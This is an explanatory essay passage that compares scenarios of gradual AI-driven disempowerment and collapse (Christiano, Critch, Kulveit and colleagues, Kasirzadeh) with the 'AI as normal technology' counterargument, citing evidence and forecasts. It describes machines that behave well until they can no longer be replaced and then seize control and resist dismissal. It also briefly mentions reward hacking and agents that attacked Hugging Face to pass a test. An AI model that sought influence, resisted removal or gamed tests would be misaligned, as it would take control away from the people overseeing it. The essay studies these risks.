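The other problem is that training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A machine that wanted influence for itself would score well, because being helpful is a good way to gain responsibility. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such machines, but he finds it very plausible that this would happen by default.

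Influence-seeking machines would behave well as long as people could still replace them. Eventually society would depend on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure", in which they fail together. This would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, and the disruption would push others into conditions they had never encountered in training. The influence-seeking machines would then stop cooperating, because they would gain more by controlling what came next. People can clean up and rebuild after an ordinary industrial accident, but here they would still face capable machines that they couldn't get rid of.

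Christiano argued on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people couldn't simply go back. If they had handed their work to the equivalent of 100 billion employees, they would have no other way to get it done, and the "employees" could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them.

Reward hacking is already a small-scale example of the problem with measurable goals. The evidence for influence-seeking is much weaker, since even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test.

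### Companies that serve each other

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story about a "production web". Software learns to do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with each other, in materials, construction, property and utilities. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that they are doing harm. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. By the time people realise that the companies aren't working for them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

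Critch varies the details of the story to show how little they matter. In one version, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. Banks are too slow for the automated companies in one version, while in another some banks automate themselves to keep up. The ending is the same because competition pushes in the same direction each time. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, whoever is leading. Correcting one AI model or closing one company would therefore achieve little unless people also reduced the competitive pressure.

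The story gives a better explanation of how people could lose oversight than of why they would starve. If each company's software does what the shareholders want, it should keep them fed, and a very rich economy could feed everyone at little cost. Critch's argument therefore requires the software's goals to drift away from what the owners want. Competition could cause some of this drift. For example, a board might find that its automated chief executive loses deals while waiting for approval, and tell it to stop asking. Every board might prefer a slower pace but be afraid to slow down first. The software would then make many decisions that the board would have rejected, but this falls far short of using up the world's oxygen.

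### People whom the economy and the state no longer need

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start by asking why the economy and the state serve people as well as they do. Voting and shopping are part of the answer, but the researchers think a less visible reason may matter more, which is that companies and governments can't function without people's work.

In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People earn money by being useful and spend it on what they want, so companies make those things. If AI did nearly all the work, most of the money would stop going to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people need. Wages could rise for years before this happened. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while people still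 do the tasks that machines can't, then collapse shortly before full automation.

Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries funded by oil revenue, where governments depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could also come to listen to its citizens less, and automated police could stop protests before they grew.

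The third part of their account is culture. Harmful beliefs used to have a natural limit because they tended to die out with the people they ruined, but ideas that AI models pass to one another have no such limit. Their example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's chatbot adopted in early 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney online, where they became training data, and other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

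Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to correct another could create a new problem. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for money just as the government stopped depending on them.

They distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people live comfortably but decide very little. This wouldn't count as societal breakdown, because services and public order could be better than ever. In "absolute disempowerment", people can't afford food, energy or land because machines use those resources more profitably.

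The comparison with oil states is the best historical evidence for this account, but it doesn't show that the decline is inevitable. Norway found large amounts of oil and remained a democracy. However, it already had strong institutions, and most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed almost nobody's work or taxes.

### Small harms that add up

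*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society. A shock that society would once have survived then causes a collapse it can't recover from.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to know what is true. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids and communications. Governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents at once. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts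 grow into larger wars.

A simple formula shows when harms of this kind build up and when they fade:

capacity missing on average ≈ disruptions per year × share lost in each × years needed to repair it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has two disruptions a year, each of which removes 5% of its capacity to cope with emergencies and takes a year to repair. On average, 10% of that capacity is missing. If the number of disruptions doubles and repairs take three years, 60% is missing, even though no single disruption does more initial damage. This calculation works only while the losses don't overlap much. Halving the repair time helps exactly as much as halving the number of disruptions, so a society could face more and more AI-related harm without weakening if its repairs sped up enough to compensate.

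Many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies to this objection that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse could spread around the world, but not why it would be permanent, and the world did recover from the worst of the pandemic. It is also doubtful that a blackout would automatically cause riots, since research on disasters finds that people mostly help each other.

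### Where the four accounts differ

| Account | Speed | Harmful goals |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Slow loss of control, then probably a sudden collapse | The sudden collapse needs machines that seek influence |
| Critch | Years or decades, but under two years to lose control in one version | No machine has to want to harm people, but the companies' goals leave out human needs |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Slow throughout, with no final shock | None needed |
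| Kasirzadeh | Slow weakening, then a sudden collapse | No machine needs its own, but people give AI harmful goals |

If Christiano is right about the sudden collapse, training machines not to seek influence would prevent the worst of it. Kulveit and colleagues think that training alone can't solve the problem they describe, because society could drift away from what people need even if every machine did exactly what its owner asked. They suggest ways to slow this drift but say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

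*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional. In its scenario, people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to live. It concludes that much of the protection must come after the technology is built, through how society adopts AI and provides for people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and the one by Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. The assumption is a large one in Kasirzadeh's scenario, because advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and international trade, all of which would suffer from blackouts and division into rival blocs. A society that was falling apart might become unable to build the machines that were harming it. The objection is weaker against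 the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, in which the economy could keep growing while people lost their place in it.

### AI as a "normal" technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control.

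"AI as Normal Technology" separates what AI can do from how much people use it. Factories got little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years after the first power stations, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Hospitals and insurers, for example, often still predict risks with simple, decades-old statistical methods.

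Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people's jobs to change rather than disappear. They think more and more people will supervise AI and tell it exactly what to do, much as many workers went from doing things by hand to running machines after the Industrial Revolution. People can supervise AI without approving every action by using audits, alarms, automatic cut-offs and limits on what a machine can access. Companies would have a commercial reason to do this, because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes.

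They agree that AI could increase inequality, weaken democracy and erode trust. But they think these harms are unlikely to be existential, and they blame them on people and companies pursuing their own interests. They also note that Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on attackers.

They propose making society more resilient, meaning better able to take a shock and keep working. Their measures include early warning systems, better cyber defences, a free press and a wide choice of AI suppliers, so that a fault in one model doesn't affect everyone. Many of these measures would help even if their view of AI turned out to be wrong.

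Narayanan and Kapoor have since adjusted parts of their case. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they accept that they should have been clearer that resilience is meant for gradual, widespread harms as well as catastrophes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they emphasise that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because attackers can use AI without first reorganising a company. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect some of the transition to be painful.

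They wrote that essay in answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, who asks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) whether AI is normal. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he agrees with them about jobs but thinks the dangers justify exceptional government powers, such as the power to stop companies from releasing some models. They reply that such limits would delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most.

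Another critic, oliviahelens, also grants in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that they are probably closer to right about the job market in 2035, but argues that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies.

This is a good reply, and slow adoption is a particularly weak answer to Kulveit and colleagues because they predict a slow process. Decades of warning help only if people act on it. The more important disagreement is about whether people will still be supervising the machines at the end of those decades. Narayanan and Kapoor think that requiring a person to approve every decision would turn into rubber-stamping or lose out to "a less safe solution". Critch's story depends on the same thing happening to the audits and alarms that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

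### Whether competition forces people to hand over decisions

All four accounts become much less likely if companies and governments can afford to keep people in charge. How much it would cost them is therefore crucial. Suppose two groups of companies start with equal sales. One keeps people in charge of major decisions and grows by 3% a year, while the other automates them and grows by 5%. After t years:

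share of sales for companies run by people = 1 / (1 + (1.05/1.03)^t)

After 30 years, the companies run by people still have 36% of sales. If the automated companies grew by 13% a year, that share would be 6%. There would therefore be decades to write rules for everyone if the automated companies had a small advantage, but much less time if they had a large one.

The evidence so far suggests that the advantage is small in most of the economy. In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor cited average economic growth, US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. The unreliability of AI agents may be part of the reason. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported that a paper by Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags behind.

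Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 arguing that AI won't replace software engineers, and one from August reporting that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The second finding may not hold for long, because by the autumn OpenAI's agents were already finishing nearly half of its shorter research tasks without help. A company could gain a much larger advantage from automating its own research than from automating office work such as invoicing.

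Competition can also reward caution. Waymo was more careful than its robotaxi rival Cruise, which lost its licence in California and then shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor add that steamboats, meatpacking and aviation went through dangerous races to cut costs, which ended when governments made companies pay for poor safety. They acknowledge that this hasn't worked for social media, where it is hard to prove what caused the harm. A gradual loss of influence would be at least as hard to prove.

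They point out that a government that tolerates unsafe AI mostly harms its own people, so it has good reason to regulate even when it competes with other countries. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, and competitive pressure looks strongest there, because a general who insists on human approval can't make the enemy do the same.

### Whether people keep the skills to take decisions back

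Handing over a decision is less dangerous if people can take it back. The most direct evidence that they may lose this ability comes from medicine. A study of four Polish clinics, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, followed experienced doctors who had begun using AI to help spot growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced, and in 22.4% in the first few months afterwards. The study compared two periods and didn't assign doctors at random, so other changes may explain some of the drop.

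People may also fail to learn skills in the first place. In an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 programmers learned to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for those without one. Some people in the AI group who asked the assistant to explain things, instead of just writing the code, did much better. How people use AI seems to matter a lot, and employers and schools can influence that.

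Both studies are about individuals, who could presumably recover with practice. A society would find it much harder to recover a skill that nobody had learned for 30 years, because no one would be left to teach it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss of skills to start before machines can do the work. If students think AI will soon do a job, they have little reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people gives employers another reason to automate.

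Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will get better at controlling AI as they do less of the work themselves. They probably will, but supervising a machine is different from being able to do its work. The Patriot crews in Iraq supervised their system and still couldn't tell when it was wrong. A society that wanted to be able to take work back from machines would have to pay some people to keep practising it, as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand. Christiano warned that reducing dependence on machines on a large scale might be very expensive. Keeping up skills in a few essential services, such as power, water and hospitals, would cost far less.

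### Whether warning signs prompt action

Sudden failures often prompt governments to act, as they did after the Flash Crash and the robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan. But people can respond only to incidents they hear about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) finds that Europe's reporting duty has important limits and that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported. As examples of the danger, it cites two other incidents from 2026, one involving the software distribution site RubyGems and one in which an Australian government health portal was breached.

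Governments have done less to prepare for failures than to punish companies for them. Resilience is Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to catastrophic risks, but they admit that the record on it is "underwhelming". Building resilience requires many agencies to cooperate and spend money for years, while a president can restrict a company with one order. As of May 2026, the two knew of no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as independent audits.

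Christiano also suggests that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into dealing with the larger problem.

A gradual loss of influence might produce no incident, so Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track it with statistics, such as the share of income that goes to workers and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. This is probably the most useful proposal in the four accounts. If workers' share of income stayed near 60% while AI spread through the economy, that would be good evidence that their account is wrong. If it fell steadily for ten years, today's employment figures would no longer be reassuring. Tracking these statistics wouldn't guarantee action, though. Carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere have been public since the 1950s, and they are still rising.

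### Expert estimates of a catastrophe

Experts' estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe range from well under 1% to above 50%, partly because the experts are answering different questions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano estimated that failing to align AI with human aims would make the future 10% worse on average, though he said he had made the number up. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The second figure is higher because it includes other causes, such as a war fought with new weapons.

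Survey answers can depend on wording even when the questions are nearly the same. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. When it asked for the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. When it asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control AI, the median was 10%. The second outcome is one way the first could happen, so it can't be more likely. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond.

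The answers also vary with experience. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Forecasters with an excellent record on ordinary political and economic questions gave 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers are too poorly grounded to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but nobody can do either for an AI catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the risk to that from an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. The risk from AI might likewise turn out to be zero once researchers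 understand it better.

They are right that nobody should base a policy on the difference between 3% and 5%. But a government that ignores the estimates still has to judge the risk when it decides how much to spend on preventing it. The estimates are good enough to show that many well-informed people don't consider the danger negligible.

None of these figures measures the chance of a slow breakdown in particular. Forecasters could make more progress on narrower questions that they can check within a few years, such as whether workers' share of US income will fall below 50% by 2035 or whether hospitals could still treat patients safely during a week without AI.
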